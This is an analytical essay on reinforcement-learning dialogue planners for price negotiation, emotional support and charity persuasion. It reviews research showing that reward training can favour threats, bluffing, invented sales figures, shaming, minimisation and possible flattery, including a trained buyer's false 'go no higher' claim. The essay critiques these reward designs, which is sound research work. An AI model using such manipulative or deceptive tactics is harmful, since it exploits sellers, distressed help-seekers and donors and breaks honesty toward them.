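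A planner may also choose inappropriate strategies more often when it knows more about the other person. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), which Huang and colleagues cite for its ethical concerns, found that language models used unethical strategies more often when they could see the target's weaknesses, even if the goal was neutral. TRIP bases its choices partly on guesses about what the user wants. If TRIP was one of the two planners, comparing its adoption rates with the other planner's would give an early indication of whether such guesses increase the use of inappropriate strategies.

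### Harm to people

Huang and colleagues write that threats seriously damaged negotiation quality and relationships, that directive advice may fail to build a person's ability to cope, and that shaming could make donors less willing to give in future. These claims are reasonable, but the experiment measured only strategy adoption and task success, and no person took part in it as a seller, help-seeker or donor.

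Without a measure of how people fare, we can object to a strategy only for what it involves. Deception in a charity appeal is wrong even if the donor never finds out. But we can't conclude that directing a help-seeker leaves them worse off without knowing what happens to them.

Researchers could test some of this with people. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 36 participants held 239 conversations with customer-service agents trained on either realistic or standard simulated users. Neither the participants nor the people running the test knew which agent was which. A language model followed each conversation and updated cards suggesting where participants could take it next, so they didn't have to follow a fixed script.

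A similar study could pay people to sell an item, let them keep part of the price and pair them with a planner from the first or tenth training epoch as the buyer. The researchers could count how many sellers walked away and ask the rest whether they would deal with the buyer again. Testing minimisation on people in real distress would be much harder to justify, so they might have to ask counsellors to judge transcripts instead.

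Huang and colleagues published their paper on 14 March 2026. By October, there seems to have been no replication, published reply or longer version with the missing definitions and values. Later work on related systems hasn't filled the gap. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) introduces a new way to train persuaders and includes measures for detecting manipulation, but its method doesn't yet include ethical constraints, and the researchers have not tested the trained persuaders with people. *MIMESIS* acknowledges that optimising task rewards can favour manipulation, but its measures don't cover users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

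## Price negotiation: threats, hard demands and sellers that give way

The effect of pressure is easier to see in price negotiation than in the other two tasks, because the seller's replies usually contain a price. Huang and colleagues print one complete negotiation, over a sofa and loveseat, as an example of a buyer using psychological pressure to push the price down. The seller lowers its price about as much after ordinary messages as after threats.

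### The sofa negotiation, move by move

The buyer opens by asking whether the set is still available, then offers $380. The seller says it could come down to $550. After that, every message from the buyer brings a lower price:

| Buyer's message | Strategy | Seller's reply | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The style is bulky and the fabric dated | Subjective criticism (inappropriate) | $520 | $30 |
| If the set doesn't sell, the seller may have to pay movers | Threat-making (inappropriate) | $500 | $20 |
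| Similar sets have recently sold for about $430 | Inform (ordinary) | $480 | $20 |
| "$420 cash, final price" | Aggressive demands (inappropriate) | $450 | $30 |
| $450 is above the buyer's limit | Counter without a price (ordinary) | $430 | $20 |
| "$420 right now or no deal" | Threat-making (inappropriate) | $420 | $10 |

The four inappropriate moves bring the price down by $90, or $22.50 each on average, and the two ordinary ones by $40, or $20 each on average. If the seller had conceded $10 less after any one of the inappropriate moves, the averages would be equal.

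The demand may not have caused even the $30 drop after "final price". In that message the buyer also raised its offer from $380 to $420, and the seller's reply of $450 is halfway between $420 and its previous price of $480. A polite offer of $420 might have had the same effect. The final drop, however, understates what the ultimatum could have achieved, since the two sides were only $10 apart.

The labels are also a poor guide to which messages are manipulative. The remark about movers is closer to a warning than a threat, because the buyer can't control whether the set sells to somebody else. The claim about recent sales is more suspect, even though it comes from a strategy on the standard list. The buyer in this kind of simulation normally knows only the item's description and its own target price, so the speaking model probably invented the sales. If it did, this claim is the clearest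 deception in the negotiation.

The dialogue therefore shows a seller that concedes to almost anything, so it doesn't show that threats work better than information. One dialogue chosen as an illustration couldn't establish that anyway.

### What moves a language model

Experiments without threats have also found language models to be weak sellers. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had each of four small OpenAI models bargain with itself over a house, and compared the results with negotiations between people. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain. The model sellers often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

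The models also responded little to who had the stronger position. Shah and colleagues varied each side's time pressure and the quality of its alternatives to a deal. When the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both cases. A real seller can ignore a buyer's threat to walk away if three other buyers are interested, but may have to take it seriously if there are none. A planner that practises on models like these would have trouble learning to tell these situations apart.

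Some of the models bluffed about their alternatives without being trained to. GPT-o4-mini made up an outside option in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people. With only 100 negotiations per model, these differences could be due to chance.

Models that already give way easily can concede more under pressure. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*. They built a platform, NegotiationArena, and had GPT-4 play against copies of itself. They told some copies to insult and humiliate the opponent, and others to pretend to be desperate and beg. Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by 20%.

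Insults were riskier. In one game, the first player has $100 to divide, the two players can exchange offers, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Without special instructions, the second player almost never got more than half. When instructed to insult its opponent, it won 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie, but its average payoff stayed at about $49. Games without an agreement count as ties, so the win rate excludes the cases in which insults did the most damage and makes them look more effective than they were.

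Bianchi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to propose a price halfway between the last two offers, as the sofa seller did at $450, and sometimes did so when it made no sense. In one version of the game, the buyer valued an item at roughly ten times what it cost to make, and in 41% of cases the buyer answered the seller's opening price with a higher offer. A buyer can exploit this habit without threats or insults by opening with an extremely low offer.

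The gains from tough bargaining depend on the opponent. Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave copies of GPT-4-turbo different personalities and had them divide $100. Disagreeable agents that reached a deal with agreeable ones took $67 if they made the first offer and $59 if they didn't. But disagreeable agents failed to reach a deal more often than most other personalities, and with these failures counted as zero, the more accommodating agents had the highest average payoffs.

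The advantage of toughness largely disappeared when the two sides had several goods to divide and valued them differently. Each side could give up what it cared about least, so it could gain more from finding a good exchange than from pushing harder. CraigslistBargain scores only the price, so a planner gains little by looking for such exchanges.

These agents didn't always yield to an ultimatum either. In 130 of the games with several goods, bargaining reached the last round, where refusing the offer meant getting nothing, and the agents still refused 49% of the time. The sofa seller's compliance therefore isn't inevitable for a language model.

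Models also differ in how they respond to intimidation. *Kiss up, Kick down* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gave each player an avatar and let it see its opponent's. With the mildest type of avatar, GPT-4o asked for an average of $57 out of $100 against an equally mild opponent and $52 against the most aggressive-looking one. It also accepted smaller shares from aggressive-looking opponents. The opponent's appearance had no measurable effect on what Claude 3 Haiku asked for overall, but it had a slight effect after a rejection.

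The largest comparison of styles is a competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues described in 2025. People wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another well over 100,000 times. As Shah and colleagues summarise it, agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and were better at finding deals that benefited both sides. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Rewarding agents for a better price therefore favours dominance over warmth. Only language models bargained, so the competition doesn't show how people would react to either style.

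### What negotiators learn when the reward is a better price

Negotiating programs learned to deceive to get better deals before large language models existed. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to divide books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The agents first imitated human dialogues and then learned from the value of the deals they made. Some began to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later appear to compromise by giving it up. Noh and Chang date the study of agents that misrepresent their intentions to 2017. Huang and colleagues included deception in their planners' list of strategies, but nobody had given it to the Facebook agents as a strategy.

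The best recent evidence comes from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which language models bargained over groceries such as rice and soap. In each round, both sides submitted a price and a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Another model, GPT-5.2, saw both sides' true limits and rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying.

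Even before training, the models misled the other side but gained little from it. When only one side knew both sides' limits, that side's average honesty score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models tested, yet it got the worse deal. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured only 29% of the available gain as an informed seller, while the uninformed buyer got 70%.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own profit. If a seller would accept no less than $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay no more than $2, training the buyer would lower the price by 45 cents, and training the seller would raise it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training method. The trained buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72. Honesty fell even though the training limited how far the model could move from its original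 behaviour, so such a limit doesn't seem to prevent the problem at the strength they used.

With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to shop elsewhere. The seller had learned to exploit a buyer that failed to protect its own interests. This part of its gain is unlikely to carry over to people, because most people won't pay more than $2 for rice if they know the next stall sells the same rice for $2.

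The fall in honesty is also hard to interpret. The researchers found that the trained model could make much more aggressive offers while keeping almost the same pleasantries as the original. GPT-5.2 saw the offers as well as the messages, so it may have rated a bland line about a fair price as less honest because the price beside it was worse. Some of the measured dishonesty could therefore be hard bargaining. The polite wording also makes a planner harder to monitor, because counting threats in the text would miss the aggressive offers.

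*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports a clearer lie. Its buyer, which first became too aggressive during training and then learned to keep the seller talking, had a budget of $56 for an item listed at $70. It opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, saying it could "go no higher" even though its budget allowed another $26. Its private reasoning described this line as a strong pressure point, and it got the item for $30. Unlike the mattress buyer's false final offer, this bluff came from a model that training had rewarded for low prices.

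The same researchers also changed the seller's behaviour, which gives a rough idea of which tactics work on a language model. The percentages below show how much of the possible saving the buyer captured when there was a deal, so a low figure means the seller did well:

| Seller's behaviour | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44% | 84% |
| Begging | 42% | 70% |
| Insults and threats | 14% | 50% |
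| Refusing nearly every offer | 2% | 13% |

Begging barely helped the seller against GPT-5.4, although it worked against GPT-4 in NegotiationArena. Insults and threats helped much more, but refusing to move on price helped most. This suggests that much of the benefit of hostility may come from firmness. The hostile seller may have conceded less than the neutral one, and the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of its language.

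The trained buyer earned less against a stronger seller. It had trained against a copy of the model it started from. Against that kind of seller, it earned an average reward of 0.77 and closed 92% of possible deals. Against GPT-5.4, its reward fell by nearly half, to 0.41, and its deal rate fell to 75%. It still did better than any other buyer tested, so it had learned more than how to exploit one opponent.

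An agent trained on price can bargain without open hostility. *EvoEmo*, whose sellers began to invent deadlines, searches for sequences of emotions that an agent can express during a negotiation. The best sequences increased the buyer's savings, success rate and speed when it negotiated with other language models. The agent can use an expression of disappointment or urgency as a bargaining tool, whether or not it reflects anything real.

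*PRISMA* (Kajare, Priya and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler list of strategies. Its agent negotiates in job interviews and over the sharing of camping supplies. It can choose from 11 ways of handling the other side's emotions, such as active listening, perspective-taking and problem-solving, or use none. It learned from examples of preferred responses rather than only from the terms it obtained. The list contains no threats, so the agent cannot choose one. But even a gentle strategy can serve the employer's interests. In one of the paper's examples, a candidate wants a high salary and the agent responds by emphasising promotion and growth. Whether that is a fair counter-offer depends on whether the promotion is real.

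### How people respond to threats and anger

None of these experiments tested whether people give way as language models do, but decades of psychological research suggests that threats may work on people too. In 2004, Gerben van Kleef and two colleagues had people sell mobile phones over a computer to a buyer whose offers and messages were scripted. Sellers conceded more to an angry buyer than to a happy one, apparently because they inferred that the angry buyer was less able to raise the offer.

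In 2011, Marwan Sinaceur, van Kleef, Margaret Neale and colleagues compared anger with threats, also using typed messages from a simulated counterpart. Threats produced larger concessions than anger did, partly because the person making them seemed calmer and more in control. A dialogue planner could easily produce calm threats like these. Sinaceur and Neale had earlier found that a threat's effect depends on its timing and on how openly the negotiator states it.

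The effect of anger also depends on the recipient's position. In experiments that Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens published in 2006, anger won concessions from people with poor alternatives but not from people with good ones. Van Kleef and Stéphane Côté found in 2007 that powerful negotiators demanded more when they considered the other side's anger inappropriate. In 2013, Côté, van Kleef and Ivona Hideg reported that people demanded more from a counterpart who faked anger, because they trusted that person less. Bianchi and colleagues summarise the human research as showing that anger can be profitable but very risky.

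In the human studies, a person's alternatives help determine whether they respond to pressure by conceding or pushing back. Bargaining power had little effect on the models in Shah and colleagues' experiment, which is a serious flaw in a training partner. If a simulated seller responds in much the same way whether or not it has other buyers, the planner can't learn when people would object.

Training with more realistic simulated sellers might not stop the planner from making threats. Suppose that 40% of sellers have no other buyer and accept a threatening offer 60% of the time, while the other 60% have alternatives and accept it 10% of the time. Threats then succeed with 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30% of sellers, the same rate as in the earlier invented example. If ordinary offers succeed half the time with both groups, a planner that treats all sellers alike should never threaten.

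But a planner that can tell the two groups apart will do best by threatening the sellers with no alternative and making ordinary offers to the rest. Its success rate is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 54%, compared with 50% for ordinary offers alone. TRIP already gives its planner guesses about what the other person wants, and a similar guess about whether a seller has an alternative would be enough to separate the groups. In this case, better simulation would reduce the number of threats but direct the remaining ones at the sellers least able to refuse.

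The laboratory results may overstate how well pressure works in an online marketplace. Participants have usually agreed to take part in the whole negotiation, whereas a Craigslist seller can stop replying without losing anything. The participants' counterparts also followed scripts and did not adapt over many turns as a trained planner can. Some of the simulated gains should therefore carry over to people, mainly those in a weak position, but the size of a gain against GPT-4.1 is a very poor guide to its size against people. Bluffing about a limit may carry over better than open threats, because the other side can't easily detect it and so has less reason to leave.

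Pressure is most likely to work on people in debt collection, since a debtor can't switch to a different creditor. Researchers are already building language-model agents for this kind of negotiation. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that all the relevant information except the loan details is private, so the collector has to judge whether a claim of hardship is true. *EmoDebt* (2025) chooses the agent's emotional response with a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats what has worked and changes what hasn't.

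*EQ-Negotiator* (2025) sorts the debtor's emotional state into seven categories, and its instructions favour anger over fear or sadness when the debtor resists or becomes defensive. A debtor frightened of losing their home may sound defensive, and the agent could then mistake this fear for anger and respond to the wrong emotion.

*Everyone is unique* (2026) partly changes the reward by training its agent, DebtGPT, to improve both long-term repayment and the debtor's experience of the conversation. This should discourage hostility but, as with DialogXpert, a pleasant conversation can still end in worse terms for the other side. For example, a debtor who agrees to an unaffordable plan may not realise it until the first payment is due.

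## Emotional support: minimising, directing and the reward for quick relief

Emotional support is the easiest of the three tasks to misjudge, because the planner succeeds when a critic decides, usually within a few turns, that the help-seeker feels better. A person who leaves the conversation feeling better may never learn that the supporter misunderstood the problem, whereas a debtor finds out when a repayment plan is unaffordable. Negotiation also produces a price that anyone can check.

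### Exploring before advising

ESConv's three stages (exploration, comforting and action) are adapted from Clara Hill's model of helping. Hill's middle stage was insight, in which the helper offers new interpretations of the person's feelings and behaviour. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues replaced insight with comforting because they thought reinterpretation was too risky for inexperienced supporters. For a similar reason, they left out challenging, in which the helper points out contradictions or irrational beliefs. Huang and colleagues later added confrontation to their planners' list of strategies as an inappropriate one, although it resembles challenging, which professionals use.

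Exploration usually comes first because a supporter who doesn't know what is wrong can only guess what would help. Liu and colleagues warn that irrelevant advice, such as telling someone to go for a walk, may be offensive or harmful, but they also warn against offering only comfort. They let supporters change the order of the stages to suit the person. In their data, human supporters asked questions mainly at the start and made more suggestions later. Questions were the most common strategy, at 20.9% of messages, while suggestions made up 15.6%.

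Another experiment tested with people whether the timing of strategies matters. One chatbot chose its strategies based on the conversation, and another chose at random but used each strategy about as often as human supporters do. In 100 comparisons, participants preferred the first chatbot 56 times and the second 36 times. They found the first chatbot's suggestions more helpful 48 times and the second's 27 times. Since the two used a similar mix of strategies, the difference probably came from when they used them.

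Exploration takes time. The ESConv conversations average 29.8 messages and 22.6 minutes, and Liu and colleagues discarded any with fewer than 16 messages. PPDPP, which was trained on ESConv, allows at most eight turns, or 17 messages counting the help-seeker's opening one. Its conversations average 4.56 turns, or about ten messages, so most would have been too short to include in ESConv.

ESConv's help-seekers rated their own distress from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 afterwards. This drop overstates how well the supporters usually did, because Liu and colleagues generally kept only conversations in which distress fell by at least one point. But three quarters of the conversations were about something the person was going through at the time, and the ratings came from the help-seekers themselves, whereas a planner's critic has only the transcript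 to judge from.

### How a brush-off can count as success

Suppose a help-seeker writes that they have slept badly since their sister stopped speaking to them. A minimising supporter replies that siblings fall out all the time and she'll soon come round. The simulated help-seeker says thanks, that's a relief. If the critic returns "feels better" nine times and "problem solved" once, PPDPP would end the conversation as a success after one turn, with a reward of 0.55.

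A directing supporter tells the person to ring their sister tonight and apologise, and the person agrees. A promise to act looks more like a solution than relief does, so suppose four of the ten answers are "problem solved". The reward is then 0.7, even though the supporter does not know who should apologise.

A third supporter asks what happened and learns that the sisters argued about caring for their father, who has dementia, and that the help-seeker now looks after him alone. The supporter acknowledges how exhausting this must be and, on the third turn, suggests asking about respite care. The two unfinished turns carry a total penalty of 0.2, so the critic's answers must average 0.75 to match the minimising supporter and 0.9 to match the directing one. That requires five answers of "problem solved" in the first case and eight in the second. Asking what happened also makes those answers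 less likely, because the dialogue the critic assesses now includes a problem that no short conversation can solve.

The replies in this example are invented, but Huang and colleagues did find that minimisation and directing were associated with higher success in simulation. The threshold for success may also be lower than the example assumes. In the main text of their paper, Deng and colleagues count an average of exactly 0.5 as success, so ten answers of "feels better" would be enough, but their appendix requires more than 0.5.

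Even ordinary strategies can bring success with little exploration of the patient's problem. In the job-loss conversation that PPDPP finished in three turns, the planner chose to reflect the patient's feelings, then to reassure, then to provide suggestions, but never to ask a question. The last reply contained no suggestion, only a promise to find ways to cope together. In ChatGPT's longer conversation without a planner, the patient mentioned lying awake at night and being afraid of failing to support a family. The patient in the shorter conversation may have had the same worries, but they never came up.

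### Is directing always bad?

Research on human conversations gives little reason to think that minimising helps. The communication scholar Brant Burleson and others rank comforting messages by how far they acknowledge and explore the other person's feelings. Messages that dismiss those feelings, or tell the person how they ought to feel, rank lowest, and people consistently rate them as the least helpful. Many of these studies asked people to judge written messages in imagined situations, so they are better evidence of what people dislike than of lasting harm.

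In a 1986 study, Darrin Lehman, John Ellard and Camille Wortman interviewed people whose spouse or child had died in a road accident several years earlier. The bereaved valued contact with others who had suffered a similar loss and the chance to express their feelings. They often said that advice and encouragement to recover were unhelpful.

Bereavement is especially ill-suited to advice, since nothing the person does can reverse it. For practical problems, the timing of advice matters more. Bo Feng found in 2009 that people rated advice more highly when it followed emotional support and a discussion of the problem. This order resembles ESConv's stages, although Feng put emotional support first.

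Some people also do well with a directive therapist. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Larry Beutler and colleagues found that directive treatment worked better for clients with little resistance to influence, while those who tend to resist benefited more from a less directive approach. But in a 1993 trial with problem drinkers, William Miller and two colleagues found that the more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. Therapists may have confronted the most resistant clients more often, so confrontation may not explain all of the extra drinking.

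A rise in directing during training could therefore reflect better or worse support. It is good support to tell someone with chest pains to call an ambulance before asking about their feelings, but not to tell a stranger to apologise to their sister. Under the ESConv definition that Kang and colleagues reproduce, supporters may make suggestions but should "not overstep and tell them what to do". The difference is whether the person remains free to decide, which a strategy label doesn't capture well.

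### What human raters preferred

Deng and colleagues had three annotators compare PPDPP's replies with those of three prompted systems, ProCoT, Ask-an-Expert and ICL-AIF. Ask-an-Expert uses a second language model to generate a description of how the patient feels, why, and what the therapist should do. ICL-AIF gets suggestions from a model that acts as a coach. In each cell, the first figure is the share of comparisons PPDPP won and the second is the share it lost. The rest were ties.

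| Rival | Exploring the problem | Comforting | Suggestions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-an-Expert | 31% to 15% | 14% to 27% | 52% to 12% | 34% to 24% |
| ProCoT | 27% to 21% | 34% to 20% | 38% to 15% | 30% to 11% |
| ICL-AIF | 35% to 12% | 32% to 28% | 33% to 29% | 29% to 22% |

PPDPP's widest lead was on suggestions, and its only loss was to Ask-an-Expert on comforting. Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to Ask-an-Expert's largely empathetic guidance, and argue that a supporter should also explore and solve the problem. The raters preferred PPDPP overall, which supports this argument. Their scores for exploration are also evidence that training did not make PPDPP skip exploration altogether.

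Still, a developer who relied on the critic's verdicts would have seen only an improvement and missed that PPDPP was less comforting. Its success rate by those verdicts was 84.6%, compared with 80.0% for Ask-an-Expert. The annotators were judging someone else's conversation, so their ratings don't show which system a distressed person would have found more helpful.

Kang and colleagues developed more detailed criteria with four psychologists. Three of these make up the help-seeker's satisfaction. Acceptance is whether the seeker would take the reply without discomfort or resistance, effectiveness is whether the reply is likely to make a negative emotion or attitude more positive, and sensitivity is whether it considers the seeker's mood, needs and circumstances. The fourth criterion, alignment, is whether the reply carries out the chosen strategy. Online workers then scored replies from 1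 to 5, and Kang and colleagues counted a satisfaction score below 3 as a failure.

| Version of ChatGPT | Preference bias (B) | Failing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1.38 | 16.7% |
| Told to revise its own reply | 1.60 | 21.2% |
| Told to criticise its reply, then revise it | 1.53 | 17.4% |
| Given strategies by a trained planner | 0.36 | 8.0% |
| Given the human supporter's strategy | – | 3.8% |

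The study concludes that stronger preference bias leads to more poor replies. The trained planner, which had learned only by imitating people, halved these failures. It also matched the human supporters' choices more accurately, with an F1 score of 21.1 compared with 13.5 for unaided ChatGPT, so the improvement could come from choosing better strategies rather than from choosing them more evenly.

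The head-to-head comparisons support this doubt. Raters preferred the self-criticising version to unaided ChatGPT by 50.5% to 24.5%, even though it was more biased. Another version, which received commonsense inferences about the situation from a separate model, was about as accurate as the self-criticising version and much less biased (0.95 instead of 1.53). Yet it beat unaided ChatGPT in 52.1% of comparisons, only slightly more often than the self-criticising version did. If bias were the main problem, we would expect a larger difference between the two versions.

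Some language models rarely explore a person's problem, even without reinforcement learning, and a reward for quick relief does not correct this. GPT-4 chose to ask a question in 1.4% of cases, compared with 16.6% for the human supporters. Kang and colleagues found that most of the models they examined expressed empathy before they had learned enough about the problem.

### Training on a simulated person's feelings

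*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for how a simulated user feels at the end of a conversation, rather than for whether a critic judges the problem solved. The simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply it reasons about its reaction, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes its next message. The reward is the final score divided by 100. A conversation can last up to ten turns, and extra turns carry no penalty, so the model can spend turns listening without reducing its reward.

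The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. The best version, which writes out its reasoning before each reply, raised the model's average emotion score on their benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad state fell from 76% to 9%.

By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated user in both training and testing, so much of the gain could reflect what pleases DeepSeek-V3. The trained model scored 59.6 when tested with a more reserved and demanding version of the user. Training with the demanding user didn't help, as the resulting model scored only 44.7 with that user and 66.4 with the ordinary one. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a harsh user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from.

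The change in strategies was almost the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. Advice remained rare, while praise and what the researchers call "deep empathy" became much more common. The researchers interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy and deny that the model exploited the reward. Their main evidence is that its higher scores did not come simply from longer replies, but this does not rule out the possibility that the model raised its scores through flattery.

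Their categories could include both flattery and deceit. Praise covers the person's qualities, thoughts and actions, and can be deserved encouragement. Deep empathy includes agreeing with the person's view through self-disclosure, and telling a story from the supporter's own life. The model would have to invent such a story, as happened in TRIP's charity appeal. To check for flattery, researchers could include help-seekers who have treated somebody badly and see whether the model still takes their side.

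The emotion score has some outside support, since it correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about helping relationships. But a correlation that holds for ordinary replies may weaken once a model is trained to raise the score, as Goodhart's law predicts.

### Rewarding the right strategy

Other developers reward the model for choosing the same strategy as a human supporter. *CARE* (2025) combines this reward with checks that the model's reasoning contains four steps in the right order, ending in a support plan. People often use several strategies in one message, so *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) describes a reward for matching the whole sequence. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (2025) rewards the model for both accuracy and confidence in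 its choice.

These rewards depend on matching the human's choice of strategy, not on whether a simulated person gives in or cheers up. No human supporter's message in ESConv is labelled "minimisation", so a model gains nothing by choosing it. But the model could still minimise a person's problem with a message such as "She'll soon come round", which could pass as affirmation and reassurance. The rewards also penalise a different choice that might have worked just as well.

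*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses tree search to find better and worse strategies at the same point in a conversation, then trains a language model to prefer the better ones. It reports more accurate strategy choices and less preference bias. Tree search and training can therefore make a model less reliant on a few favoured strategies when they reward something other than quick success.

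*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) trains a comparison model to improve the help-seeker's emotions, using PPDPP's verdict scale to judge whole replies. GPT writes two replies at each turn, and the model learns to prefer the one whose simulated continuations get better verdicts, from "feels worse" to "solved". As with CSTPO, training can directly reinforce a dismissive sentence if it brings quicker relief in simulation.

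*PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that reward signals for emotional support are unreliable and that reinforcement learning can make replies more repetitive. Its reward model therefore scores the reasoning steps as well as the reply, and the paper reports more empathy with no loss of variety. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) scores replies on "non-lecturing empathy", among other qualities, which should penalise directing.

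The reward in *MOCC-R1* (2026) addresses the gap between a plan and its wording:

final reward = quality × [α + (1 − α) × consistency]

Consistency is the lower of two scores, one for the plan and one for how well the reply carries it out. If α is 0.5, a reply with a quality of 0.8 but a consistency of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A reply with a quality of 0.3 can't get more than 0.3, even if its consistency is perfect. A model therefore can't get a high reward through consistency alone, but the quality score still has to distinguish comfort from flattery.

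Researchers don't seem to have tested any of these models with people in distress. A test could start from ESConv's procedure, in which help-seekers rated their distress before and after each conversation. Asking participants again a week later would show whether the relief had lasted and whether they had been able to use the advice.

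## Charity persuasion: shaming, coercion and whether they move people

Planners for charity persuasion train on promises from simulated donors, so no real money is given. A real donation would be easier to verify than a help-seeker's relief, because one can check whether the money arrived.

### Why a promise is a poor reward

Some people in PersuasionForGood agreed to donate and then gave nothing, while others gave without having agreed to. A simulated donor can do neither because it has no money.

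Counting promised donations as successes overstates how well most strategies work, probably most of all for pressure. Someone convinced by the charity's work has little reason to back out later, but someone who agreed because the persuader implied that only a selfish person would refuse can escape the pressure by promising and then not paying.

In an invented example, 40 out of 100 people promise to donate when a planner gives them information, and all 40 do. When the planner shames people instead, 60 out of 100 promise to donate, but only 30 do. A planner rewarded for promises will learn to shame people, even though giving information would raise a third more money if everyone donated the same amount.

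Repeated asking can also look more effective in simulation than it would be with people. Suppose a simulated donor has a 15% chance of saying yes to each request, no matter how often it has refused. The chance of at least one yes in ten requests is then 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%. If a person's chance of agreeing halved after every refusal, that figure would be only 27%, even if the person stayed to hear all ten requests.

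Suppose a more considerate persuader explains the charity's work, asks once and accepts the answer, and succeeds 40% of the time with both simulated donors and people. This persuader would do better with people but far worse in simulation. The usual reward also gives a planner no reason to accept a refusal, since the penalty for failing to get a donation is far larger than the penalty for another turn.

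These mechanisms could explain why Huang and colleagues associate shaming and over-solicitation with more donation commitments. A planner can succeed with only one tactic if it reliably gets people to agree to donate, and PPDPP came to rely almost entirely on one strategy in this task.

### A penalty for changes of mind

One way to discourage empty promises is to subtract something when a donor is likely to break one. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, use the reward

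reward = 0.4 · agreement + 0.4 · donation − 0.2 · change of mind

Their printed formula repeats the change-of-mind symbol in the first term, but the text makes clear that this term is for agreement. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, the possible outcomes are worth:

| What the donor does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Agrees and gives the full amount | 0.8 |
| Agrees and gives nothing | 0.2 |
| Refuses and gives nothing | 0 |

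In the invented example, shaming would earn an average of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30, slightly less than information, which would earn 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. Without the penalty, shaming would earn 0.36 and be the better choice.

But a broken promise still earns the planner more reward than an honest refusal, so it can gain by extracting promises from people who will never donate. The penalty's weight would have to be at least 0.4 to remove this incentive.

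The penalty may also discourage a good outcome, which is persuading someone who at first refuses. Zeng and colleagues count changes of mind in either direction when they describe the human data. If the penalty does the same, the planner scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 when a person refuses, thinks it over and then gives the full amount, the same as it scores for a broken promise.

Their planner uses a form of Q-learning to choose among 27 strategies. After each exchange, a small network estimates the donor's personality from what both sides have just written. The estimate consists of 81 numbers based on the traits and values that PersuasionForGood participants reported in questionnaires. The system then usually retrieves a sentence that a human persuader wrote in that dataset, and has a language model write one only if nothing fits well enough. This limits its ability to invent new threats or lies,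 although a human persuader's personal story becomes false when a machine tells it.

Zeng and colleagues trained the planner on 1,000 simulated conversations and compared six versions on 240 test conversations each. Three versions used the personality estimates, and four included the penalty. The version with the lowest total for changes of mind had both. A version with both also had the highest donations, slightly ahead of the one that used personality estimates without the penalty. The paper shows the results as curves, so it's hard to say how large the differences were.

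More importantly, the reward and the test score both came from three small networks that predicted agreement, donations and changes of mind from the text. No simulated donor paid anything or broke a promise. On the human data, the networks explained 15.5% of the variation in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement, the last of which was not significantly better than zero. The planner may have learned to choose sentences that the networks associate with kept promises, whether or not those sentences would make a person more likely to pay.

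The simulated donor, a version of the language model Mistral, is also far too enthusiastic. In a sample conversation, the persuader praises it for caring, and it replies that it would love to contribute. When the persuader asks how much, the donor starts to talk like the fundraiser, asking, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" It adds that this could provide emergency food for five children for a month, which works out to little more than one cent per child per day.

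Still, a penalty based on what people did after a conversation uses information that isn't in the transcript. Ma and colleagues' condition that a commitment must stand at the end of the conversation doesn't provide this information, because a donor may break the promise an hour later. However, a donor who pays to escape the conversation and resents it for months would still count as a complete success under a penalty for broken promises.

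### What guilt and pressure do to real donors

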